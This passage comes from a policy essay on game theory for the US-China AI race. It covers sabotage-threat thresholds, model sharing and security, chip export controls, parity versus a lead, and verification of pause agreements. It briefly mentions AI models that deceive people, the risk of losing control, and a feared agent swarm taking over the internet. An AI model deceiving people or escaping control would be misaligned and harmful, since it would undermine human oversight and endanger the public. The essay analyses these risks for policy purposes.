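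The type of attack matters for the same reason. Covert interference that delays a project by a few months leaves the racer with nearly everything it had, so it might as well try again. An attack on its data centres would do much more damage, but would also be more likely to start a war.

Even if the threat deters nobody, carrying it out may still be of some use. When a stopped racer gets 6, two states that race and attack each other under the absolute rule get 3.8 each on average. That is better than the 3 they would get from an undisturbed race, because the attacks have a 36% chance of stopping both projects. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that sabotage can be worthwhile without preventing every attempt. But the game fixes the penalty for attacking at 1, and the risk of war could easily outweigh a gain of 0.8.

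Two of the three critics have since proposed ways to make racing less attractive without relying on attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If losing the race became less frightening, winning it would also be worth less. Suppose a holder could keep 4 when its rival raced successfully, and the racer gained only 5. Holding would then be the better choice even without attacks, because it would yield 6 rather than 5 if the rival held, and 4 rather than 3 if the rival raced.

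Resilience makes the difference between winning and losing the race smaller, as do Tan's shared prize and a smaller winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model. It is a promising option for a state whose nuclear forces and infrastructure can withstand a rival's AI. But it would not help against a superintelligence that nobody controls, and neither would extra submarines.

### The sprint to the line and the wait for the follower

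In the game, a state either holds or races, but in practice an absolute threshold lets a state race without risking an attack as long as it stays below the line. The first state to get just below the line can wait there with its models trained and its researchers ready. If the agreement later collapses, it will have less far to go than a rival still approaching the line. Both states therefore have a reason to get there as quickly as they can.

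A model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows the same behaviour. They wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. The model has two firms, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can develop at any speed up to a maximum, and the safe level of capability rises more slowly than that maximum. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm goes above the safe level.

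If the firms start tied and below the safe level, their cautious strategy is to race at full speed until they reach it, then advance only as fast as it rises. If the safe level starts 12 months of full-speed work ahead of them and rises half as fast as they can develop, they will race for 24 months before slowing down.

How willing firms are to slow down depends on the risk. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, in which each firm responds only to the current state of the race. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At levels in between, either can occur. Fudenberg and Koh construct the cautious strategy only where the risk is at least as great as the growth the firms would give up. For example, if profits would grow by 10% a year at full speed and 5% at the safe pace, a constant risk above the safe level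 would have to be at least 5% a year.

The sprint does no harm in this model because there is no danger below the safe level. A government that sets a threshold can't be sure of that. If it puts the line too high, or its tests miss an ability, both states will pass the real danger point at full speed, with no time to notice a problem. The end of the sprint may be the most dangerous part. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race at first, because a leader that knew its rival was far behind could take the time to be careful. But a follower that saw the leader about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. If Tan is right, monitoring should come with a promise to share the benefits, so that a follower has something to gain by waiting. Another remedy is to make developers get approval for large projects well before they reach the line, as MIRI's draft agreement would, so that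 they have to slow down as they approach it.

A relative-lead threshold does not cause a sprint to a fixed capability level, but it ties the leader's speed to the follower's. In the earlier example, a leader eight months ahead whose research ran at twice the follower's speed reached a twelve-month threshold after four months. From then on it would have to match the follower's pace, slowing down whenever the follower did, or risk an attack. If the follower doubled its speed, the leader could return to full speed, and both could begin an intelligence recursion without either crossing the threshold.

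This gives the follower a lot of control over a race it is losing. It could also make the leader more careful. A leader that has reached the limit gains nothing from faster capabilities research, so it can move people and computing power into safety without weakening its position. A similar pause occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firm in front advances to a chosen distance above the safe level and then, fearing a disaster, waits until either the safe level or its rival catches up. But if the rival catches up when both firms are too far above the safe level, they start racing again despite that fear. A relative-lead threshold has no effect there, because neither firm is ahead.

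The leader could make good use of a pause if the follower took long enough to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) simulates a follower that starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, those ideas run out as the gap narrows, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months.

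Gan also finds that slowing only the leader can make the world less safe. In a version where the follower keeps racing, capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the leader's own project but raises the chance of one somewhere in the world. The cap slows the leader late, when AI is already very capable, letting the follower catch up at a dangerous point. Spreading the delay over the whole of development avoids some of this. A twelve-month lead threshold would probably also slow the leader late, because the gap is most likely to reach twelve months once AI has begun to speed up the leader's research.

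## Work out the effect on sharing and secrecy

A leader that has reached a relative-lead threshold can make an attack less likely by helping the follower catch up. It can sell the follower chips, publish its models or give the follower access to them. Under an absolute threshold, the same sharing can make things worse, because a follower that catches up with a leader near the threshold becomes a second project near it.

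Under an absolute rule, sharing a system does no harm if it is far enough below the threshold. It is hard to know how far is enough, because recipients can keep improving the model. For example, if the threshold is a score of 100 on some test and later work could add 20 points to a model's score, a cautious leader should share nothing that scores above 80.

### When sharing makes the follower safer

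Suppose the leader's system has already reached the line. As before, r is the chance that a project loses control, and d is the chance that, if the leader keeps control, its lead means subjugation for the follower. Without sharing, the follower faces a danger of r + (1 − r)d. Now suppose the leader gives the system to n other states, including the follower. Nobody can dominate the rest, so d falls to zero, but n + 1 projects could now go wrong. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹. Sharing makes the follower safer when

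1 − (1 − r)ⁿ < d

In words, the chance that at least one of the new projects loses control must be smaller than the chance of subjugation. The table uses d = 0.4 and gives the largest number of states that could receive the system before sharing would leave the follower worse off.

| Chance that each project loses control (r) | Most states that can receive the system |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
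| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 |

A government that thinks AI is very hard to control should therefore oppose sharing even when it is the one being offered the system.

The leader has less to gain from sharing. With r at 0.1, giving the system to one follower raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.19. On the earlier scale, where a disaster is a loss of 100, this adds 9 to the expected loss, and the leader also gives up its advantage. It would share only to avoid an attack that it expected to be worse than these two losses together, so a relative threshold will not produce much sharing unless the leader believes the threat of attack.

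Safety methods are easier to share. If better methods cut each project's risk from 0.1 to 0.02, the number of states in the table rises from four to 25. The methods don't bring any new project to the capability threshold, and they leave the gap between projects roughly unchanged, except where a method that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful. One drawback is that a government less afraid of losing control has less reason to hold back.

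Methods for checking on one another's AI projects are worth sharing under either rule, because a state has to measure a rival's lead or capability level before it can act on it. Delaney recommends verification research both to people who want MAIM to work and to people who would rather the United States race.

The leader could also keep the system and let others use it through a monitored service. This doesn't bring a second project to the threshold, but it does little to reassure a follower that fears domination, because the leader can cut off the service in a crisis. The follower might also use the service's answers to train a copy of the system, a technique called distillation.

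### Open models

Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's permission. In June the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 won praise in Silicon Valley for seeming to match the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). CAISI later estimated that it was about six months behind.

A Chinese open model brings almost every other country closer to both China and the United States, but it does not bring China closer to the United States. Anyone setting a relative-lead threshold therefore has to specify whether a downloaded model counts as a state's own. If it does, Russia was about six months behind the United States in June and had no reason to act under a twelve-month rule. Otherwise, Russia may be years behind, and the United States crossed the threshold long ago. Excluding downloaded models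 seems to me the better measure of safety, because they do not come with the researchers and computing power needed to build the next model.

A leader that promised to publish every model within six months of finishing it could still get five years ahead, measured at the usual pace of progress, if its research ran ten times faster than usual. Under a relative rule, the promise would therefore have to limit how much better an unpublished model could be, as well as how long it could stay unpublished.

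Publishing a model is the riskiest way to share it under an absolute rule, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so if a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, an open one might have it by May unless developers stopped publishing.

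### What chip export controls show

The United States has tried both kinds of rule in its controls on chip exports to China, so the controls are useful evidence of what happens when a government puts either into practice. They differ from triggers for attack because they are trade rules. A company that breaks one risks a penalty, and Washington can correct a mistake by changing the rule. The United States has also used them to preserve its own lead, whereas a follower would use a relative-lead threshold to limit a rival's.

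According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies until 2022. In 2018, for example, the first Trump administration's restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers covered only some of the newest manufacturing equipment. As American technology improved, China could buy better products.

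The Biden administration abandoned this approach in 2022. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. In practice, officials set a fixed limit on the performance of chips sold to China and later lowered it. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 research note from Rhodium Group, calls this "freeze-in-place", as opposed to a "sliding scale" that rises as China's chips improve.

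The aim was relative, but the limit was a fixed number, and a fixed limit preserves a lead only while China cannot make or obtain better chips elsewhere. Beijing also could not tell from "as large as possible" how large a lead would satisfy Washington. That may not matter much in a trade policy, but it would weaken a threat of attack. The limit was also not an absolute-capability threshold in the full sense, because it did not apply to American laboratories.

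Nvidia responded to the fixed limit by designing a compliant chip, the H20. It had much less raw computing power than Nvidia's best chips but better memory, so it was poor for training large models and very good for running them. Rhodium Group's analysts think China may have needed chips for running models more urgently than chips for training them. An absolute threshold based on training compute has a similar weakness.

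The second Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. He also suggested that the reversal was in return for rare-earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such trade. Governments often bargain this way over trade, but if a government made and withdrew threats of attack as part of a trade dispute, its rival would learn very little about which AI projects were safe to pursue.

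### A lead over whom, and by how much

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip that officials reportedly considered about 18 months behind the best. The H200 had 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip. A rule that keeps China 18 months behind the American frontier can therefore still let it buy much better chips than it could make.

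Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead allow exports only of chips no better than those China can make in commercial quantities. They exclude prototypes so that a Chinese company could not loosen the rule by building a few exceptional chips. Rhodium Group points out that a sliding scale of this kind still gives Beijing another reason to support its chipmakers, because each improvement in their chips would require Washington to allow better exports.

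The number of chips matters as well as their quality. Rules issued in January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers, a limit that could have allowed as many as 2 million. Phillips-Robins and Tan consider this too generous. They would aim for the United States to have about eight or nine times as much total computing power as China, slightly below their estimate of the current ratio. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow sales only while the ratio was at least ten to one.

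A simple formula shows how much these targets differ. Suppose the United States starts the year with A units of computing power and adds a, while China starts with C and makes c. To keep the ratio at R or higher, China's imports can be at most

(A + a)/R − C − c

If the United States starts with 10 units and adds 10, and China starts with 1 and makes 1, the ratio is ten to one. A ten-to-one target would therefore allow China no imports, and an eight-to-one target would allow it 0.5 units. If China could import half as much as the United States added, it would get 5 units, and the ratio would fall to about 2.9 to one. The January rule would have a smaller effect, because it covers H200s and American companies also buy newer chips.

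The result depends heavily on c, which is hard for outsiders to measure. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. In the example, if China made 2 units instead of 1, even the eight-to-one target would allow no imports. Phillips-Robins and Tan therefore advise officials to decide which mistake would be worse and set the ratio accordingly. The choice is harder for a deterrer, which cannot undo an unnecessary attack and may not survive a danger it missed.

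The smallest lead that the leader will accept can also be larger than the largest lead that the follower will tolerate. If Washington insisted on an advantage of at least eight to one and Beijing threatened to attack above five to one, no ratio would satisfy both.

### When the follower refuses help

China turned down many of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States was willing to sell it. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise says Beijing was refusing most deliveries to build demand for Chinese chips (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Kessler, meanwhile, reportedly pressed his staff to approve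 sales faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Nvidia has stopped these shipments, even though it still had American approval. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter and has left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next one. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

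The day before Kress announced the halt, the Commerce Department restricted another source of computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that from mid-February 2027, suppliers will need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from restricted countries. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Nvidia chips, possibly in data centres of this kind. Counting only the chips inside China would have underestimated the computing power available to its developers.

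Like Washington, a leader facing a relative-lead threshold might offer chips to a follower that refused them for its own reasons, leaving the gap open. The follower could then threaten to attack over a lead it had chosen not to narrow. To prevent this, the two governments could agree in advance that a lead does not count while the follower is refusing a reasonable offer of help, though they would probably disagree about what was reasonable.

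### Hidden progress

Sharing can also mean telling a rival how far a project has got. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when firms can hide their progress for a while. They extend the model described earlier, in which two firms may both keep to the safe pace, by adding a fixed delay between developing an AI model and deploying it. Until deployment, the AI model earns nothing, adds nothing to the risk and is invisible to the other firm.

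A firm that breaks the slowdown can now race in secret for the length of the delay, L. If g is the safe speed as a fraction of full speed, the firm gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. With a six-month delay and a safe speed of half the full speed, that lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap, and the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more tempting.

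As before, firms will not hold to a slowdown if the risk is low enough. If the risk is high enough, they can hold to it however long the delay is. At risks in between, they can hold to it only up to a maximum delay. Suppose full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, its rival's full-speed progress lowers them by 10% a year, and both firms discount future profits at 15% a year. The safe speed is again half of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh's equations then give these limits for a constant risk above the safe level.

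| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay the slowdown can survive |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.2% | About 5 months |
| 5.5% | About 12 months |
| 6% | About 26 months |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

With a one-year delay, firms could sustain the slowdown if they put the risk at 6%, but not at 5.2%. Both firms could still race at any delay, so even a short one does not guarantee a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having evaluators such as METR work inside them.

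The firms in this model can punish cheating only by racing. States that threaten attacks have a further problem with secrecy, because a hidden lead can be discovered suddenly. A follower that thought it was eight months behind might learn it was fourteen months behind and have to decide immediately whether to attack. Regular disclosure would give both governments time to negotiate while the lead was still growing.

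An absolute rule requires less disclosure than a relative one. A state can show that its project is below the threshold by letting inspectors run an agreed test and report only whether the system passed. Measuring a lead requires both states to reveal how good their best systems are, and the leader may think this would help its competitor. A leader beyond a relative threshold also has a strong reason to refuse disclosure. But the deterrer can't treat every refusal as proof of a dangerous lead, because governments keep many harmless projects secret.

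### Whether to secure the models

Governments that do not share openly may still lose their models to spies. *Lock down the labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for much stronger security because a finished model is a large file, and if China can steal it, the money and work put into building it bring no lasting lead. *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in 2025, goes further and describes all the leading American laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

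Anthropic argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stopped China from evading export controls and distilling American models. It also thinks such a lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader uses its advantage to take precautions. But neither argument includes the possibility of preventive action. A government that would act once a rival's lead reached twelve months would see Anthropic's plan as an attempt to cross that threshold.

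Supporters of MAIM have reasons to be wary of very strong security. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most laboratories are so poorly protected that well-resourced states can obtain their information, and they warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic. They also think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM might not want laboratories to reach the highest of five security levels, because lower security would let rivals see what was going on and, if they decided to act, use cyberattacks instead of more violent means.

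Weak security has some of the same effects as sharing, and it can keep the gap small even during a recursion if the follower can go on stealing models. But the leader cannot control who steals a model or how many do. In the earlier table, with r at 0.1, sharing stopped helping the follower once a fifth state had the system. A thief may also know less than the builders about how to control the model, which would raise r for its project.

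Part of the dispute comes from confusing knowledge of what a system can do with possession of the system. A deterrer needs to know what a system can do, and it can learn that from inspections without getting the model itself. A laboratory could therefore protect its models closely while giving foreign inspectors test results and records of its computing use. This arrangement would suit an absolute rule well. Under a relative rule, the inspections would remove a fear based on ignorance, but the security would take away one of the follower's ways of catching up. The arrangement would not fully answer Delaney's concern, since the security that keeps thieves out may also prevent a limited cyberattack and leave only more dangerous options.

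### Rival states and rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains a similar tension. Hendrycks and colleagues want superpowers to accept one another as near-equals in AI, yet they also want governments to track advanced chips, stop smuggling and protect models from theft. They answer that threats of sabotage are meant to restrain superpowers, which have a lot to lose, while restrictions on chips and models are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats may not deter. They compare these restrictions to controls on the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons, which rival powers can support together.

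This makes sense for chips. A register of where advanced chips are could help stop smugglers without preventing approved sales to China, and it could help a deterrer check on either threshold. But the 2022 controls aimed to hold back China as a whole. A government that adopts the strategy would have to decide whether a chip restriction is meant to stop terrorists or to preserve its lead, because a rival will respond very differently to each.

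The distinction is harder to maintain for models. A laboratory that wanted to keep terrorists out but let a rival government look in would need security that could stop criminals but not spies. Better AI will make that more difficult, because criminals who use it will need less skill of their own. The strongest American models already complete most of a simulated attack on a company network. Open models make the distinction even harder to maintain, since a terrorist can download one without stealing anything.

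## Decide whether near-equal rivals are safe

Sharing, spying and open models all tend to bring a follower closer to the leader, which makes an attack less likely under a relative-lead threshold. That could be enough for a government that fears only domination, but one that also fears losing control of AI has to consider how two near-equal states would behave, and whether one state with a comfortable lead would be more careful.

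### The case for advancing together

Delaney separates two claims that people often conflate under the name MAIM. The descriptive claim is that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that the safest likely route to superintelligence is for the United States and China to increase their capabilities slowly and together, with each under threat of sabotage if it tries to pull ahead. Because neither could dominate the other, neither would need to hurry, and researchers would have more time to work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its builders intend).

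The United States would give up its chance of supremacy, but Delaney thinks it would lose less than it might seem. If both countries survived indefinitely as important powers, the United States could still achieve most of its objectives, so it would have a lot to gain from negotiating.

Delaney compares the joint slowdown with two other outcomes, a nuclear war that begins with sabotage and an American race that nobody stops, but he doesn't claim that everyone should prefer the slowdown. He values the slowdown and the race by multiplying the chance of solving alignment by the value of the future that would follow. The slowdown gives extra time to solve alignment but means sharing the future with China, while the race gives no extra time and leads to a future dominated by the United States.

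He gives no numbers, so the following are illustrations. Suppose the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80%, but the threats that hold the slowdown together have a 10% chance of ending in a nuclear war, which leaves a future worth nothing. If an American-dominated future is worth 1, the slowdown is better when a shared future is worth more than

0.5 / (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.69

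An American who thought a shared future was half as good as an American-dominated one would therefore prefer to race. A Chinese official who saw little value in an American-dominated future would choose the slowdown at almost any odds. They could disagree about parity even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

The arrangement would also have to last. Delaney asks separately whether two states could maintain it for years or decades without one attempting a secret breakout, and he thinks this depends crucially on verification.

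### Two risky projects and little slack

Parity protects each state from subjugation by the other, but it leaves two projects that could escape control. The earlier estimate that this nearly doubles the risk assumes that near-equal rivals are as careful as a single leader would be, and they may well be less careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions.

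Suppose, also for illustration, that a leader with time to spare can cut its risk of failure to 5%, while two level rivals, each worried about the other, each run a 15% risk. The chance that at least one of the rivals fails is about 28%. A follower behind the careful leader faces a danger of 0.05 + 0.95d, where d is again the chance of subjugation, so it is safer at parity only if d is above 24%. If the level rivals were as careful as the leader, at 5% each, the follower would be safer at parity whenever d was above 5%. The case for parity therefore depends heavily on the two states advancing slowly, and a relative-lead threshold does not slow them down.

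Rivals may also reach parity at a bad time. In Gan's simulation, for example, capping the leader's monthly risk raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world from 80% to 97%. The follower, which gains safety knowledge at half the rate of a leader racing at full speed, accounts for 47 percentage points of that total, up from 13 without the cap.

### A lead as a safety buffer

A state that is clearly ahead can slow down without losing its place. Anthropic's chief executive relies on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that a coordinated slowdown could provide an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities without giving up the American lead. That time could greatly reduce the risk, he argues, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers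 much about alignment. Researchers can learn much more from today's models because they can act as agents and sometimes deceive people.

Gan's simulation quite strongly supports the idea of a buffer. If a leader six months ahead halts for a year and does safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both states pause for the same year, it falls to 27%. On these figures, a leader can get nearly all the benefit of a one-year agreement by itself. It cannot pause alone for much longer, because the follower would overtake it. A joint pause of two years, however, would reduce the chance to 7%.

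How long the leader can pause depends on how much the follower was learning from it. Let G be the gap, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG, and the leader stays ahead for

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

months. The number u compares learning from the leader with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would close a six-month gap in six months. If it owed half its progress to the leader, it would need just over eight months, and if it owed four-fifths, about twelve.

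The buffer makes the world much safer only if the leader uses it for safety research. In the simulation, a leader that stops research for a year but gives all its computing power to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe at 71%. AI companies earn money from customers, so governments can't assume that the companies would use a pause for safety research without being required to.

All these figures also assume that the danger ends when the first state completes its project, perhaps because it then uses its AI to protect everyone. If the follower also finishes its project and the danger continues until then, the leader's one-year pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, and even the two-year joint pause leaves 79%. This assumption matters a great deal for the choice between parity and a lead, because a leader's caution achieves little if a careless follower can still cause a disaster a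 year later. Gan presents the numbers as illustrations of a scenario, and they are more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the risk.

Anyone who accepts the buffer argument has a reason to want a bigger lead. Halving the rate at which ideas reach the follower would let Gan's leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and if it used all that time, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18%. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks the United States already has enough of an advantage in computing power to limit how much of it laboratories use for research while continuing to deploy AI. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, also thinks that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down have misread China's capabilities.

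### Why a lead may invite an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reasons for seeking a decisive lead are also reasons to expect a disaster. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. If both assumptions are true, states will see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their existence and may use force to stop it.

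Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but that contradicts the assumption that they are well informed. The leader might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, which would require a close contest that the leader might lose. The third possibility supports parity, since a follower with a good chance of winning has less reason to fight. By the same reasoning, the clear lead that gives a state time for safety research also gives its rivals the strongest reason to attack.

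A lead may also provide less control than its supporters hope. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. But builders are also most likely to lose control of a system when its capabilities grow that fast. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have so much power at home that a democracy might not survive.

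This argument depends on assumptions that Katzke and Futerman accept only for the sake of argument. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive a rival's superintelligence, a lead would not be decisive, and a follower could tolerate it. Supporters of a buffer could also say that they want a lead so that they can slow down, rather than to dominate anyone. Katzke and Futerman leave room for this by noting that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

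The follower, however, has to guess the leader's intentions. Katzke and Futerman quote an earlier essay in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read both of Amodei's essays would have reason to doubt that Americans wanted a lead only for safety.

The United States, as the leader, could try to reassure China. Delaney suggests that it could write into its models' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build an AI without this safeguard, but he doubts that the United States would accept such a restriction. He also notes that it might leave China alone even if it had a decisive advantage. It would almost certainly win, but fighting could divert resources from its own growth, end profitable trade and put American cities at risk. This would give China some comfort,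 but it depends on American leaders continuing to see their interests that way.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the others to race. The threshold game discussed earlier had the same structure under a relative-lead rule. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Katzke and Futerman rely on verification to build trust. They think it would work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That assumption was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when the companies with the most advanced projects also sell AI to the public.

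### How long an agreement between equals can last

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines what happens when two states agree to pause and one of them might cheat. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same while their computing power doubles every six months, so a state that secretly restarts its research will progress faster the later it begins. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs twelve months to overtake the halted leader, but one that waits a year needs 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. A government that watched only the gap would not notice that its time to respond had fallen by about half over those two years.

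In the model, each state pays for inspections, which have the same chance of discovering a secret programme each month. If inspectors find it in time, the other state restarts its own research. With m expected discoveries a month and w months in which to respond, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan supposes that each state gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a breakout that its rival doesn't answer, and 1 from an open race. Cheating is then not worthwhile if

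mw ≥ ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)) ≈ 0.38

When the states have twelve months to respond, they need only about a 32% chance of catching a cheat. As the time gets shorter, they need more inspections to keep the same chance. Eventually the inspections cost more than the states gain from cooperating. With Gan's illustrative costs, this happens in month 19 of the pause, when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months. At half the cost, the agreement would last until about month 32. If the agreement also required both states to do the same amount of safety research, cooperation would be worth more, and the agreement would last until month 25 at the original cost.

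A 32% chance of detection means that about two-thirds of secret breakouts would still succeed. That risk of being caught may deter a state that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but few governments would rely on it for their survival.

Two equal states have an additional problem. If neither is ahead, a state that cheats takes the lead immediately, so its rival can respond in time only if a small lead is harmless. Gan therefore asks how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. If it is Δ months of progress at the speed of an unrestrained race, and the pause has already lasted d months, a cheat needs

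12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12))

months to reach it. The twelves appear because research capacity doubles every twelve months in this model. For example, a decisive lead of twelve months takes twelve months to build at the start of the pause, but only seven after a year and less than four after two. The table compares Gan's results for equals with the results for a leader and a follower.

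| Positions of the two states | Time to respond at the start | Time to respond after 24 months | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, with much less computing power | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal computing power | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | Never holds |
| Equals, six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never holds |
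| Equals, nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 months | 2.7 months | 5.7 |
| Equals, twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 |
| Equals, eighteen-month lead is decisive | 18.0 months | 6.5 months | 22.8 |

Gan concludes that near-equals need more monitoring and that their agreements end sooner. A lead gives the leader time because a cheating follower has to erase it before getting ahead. This holds for most of the cases in the table, but two equals can keep an agreement going longer than the leader and follower in the first row if a decisive lead is longer than about 15.5 months, for example eighteen months. A government that trusts its nuclear forces to survive a rival's AI should therefore be much more comfortable with parity than one that expects a six-month lead to be fatal.

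The comparison is also somewhat unfair to equals, because their breakout counts only once they have built a lead of a stated size. In the first row, Gan counts the follower's breakout as a success as soon as the follower passes the halted leader. The leader in the simulation would still complete its project first, so the follower's breakout would not be decisive if finishing first were all that mattered.

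A lead can also make the follower less willing to cooperate. In the first row, each state expects half the control over the outcome of an open race. If the leader expected 60%, the follower would gain less from the agreement and have more reason to cheat, so the agreement would last only until month 3. Gan does not connect this share to the size of the lead, so the model can't be used to determine whether a bigger lead would make an agreement last longer overall.

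The dates also depend on how dangerous governments think a race would be. If the game uses the simulation's 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that discovers cheating would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and inspections can't prevent cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so the agreement becomes workable after about six months, but it then lasts only until month 10. The shrinking time to respond is a more reliable result than any specific date. It means a breakout could become steadily easier throughout a pause without any project crossing a relative-lead threshold.

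### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In autumn 2026, company leaders and governments began to discuss how to slow AI down in practice. Some of their proposals would freeze the gap between the United States and China, some would close it, and others would cap how capable AI can become.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

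Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. This would produce information that a deterrer needs under either threshold, though it wouldn't change the gap between rivals or cap their capabilities. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. If China did not join, this would narrow the gap, because only its rivals would slow down. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the United States should pursue this with China while "holding the line on export controls". A slowdown on those terms would at best freeze the gap between models, and it could let the gap in computing power widen.

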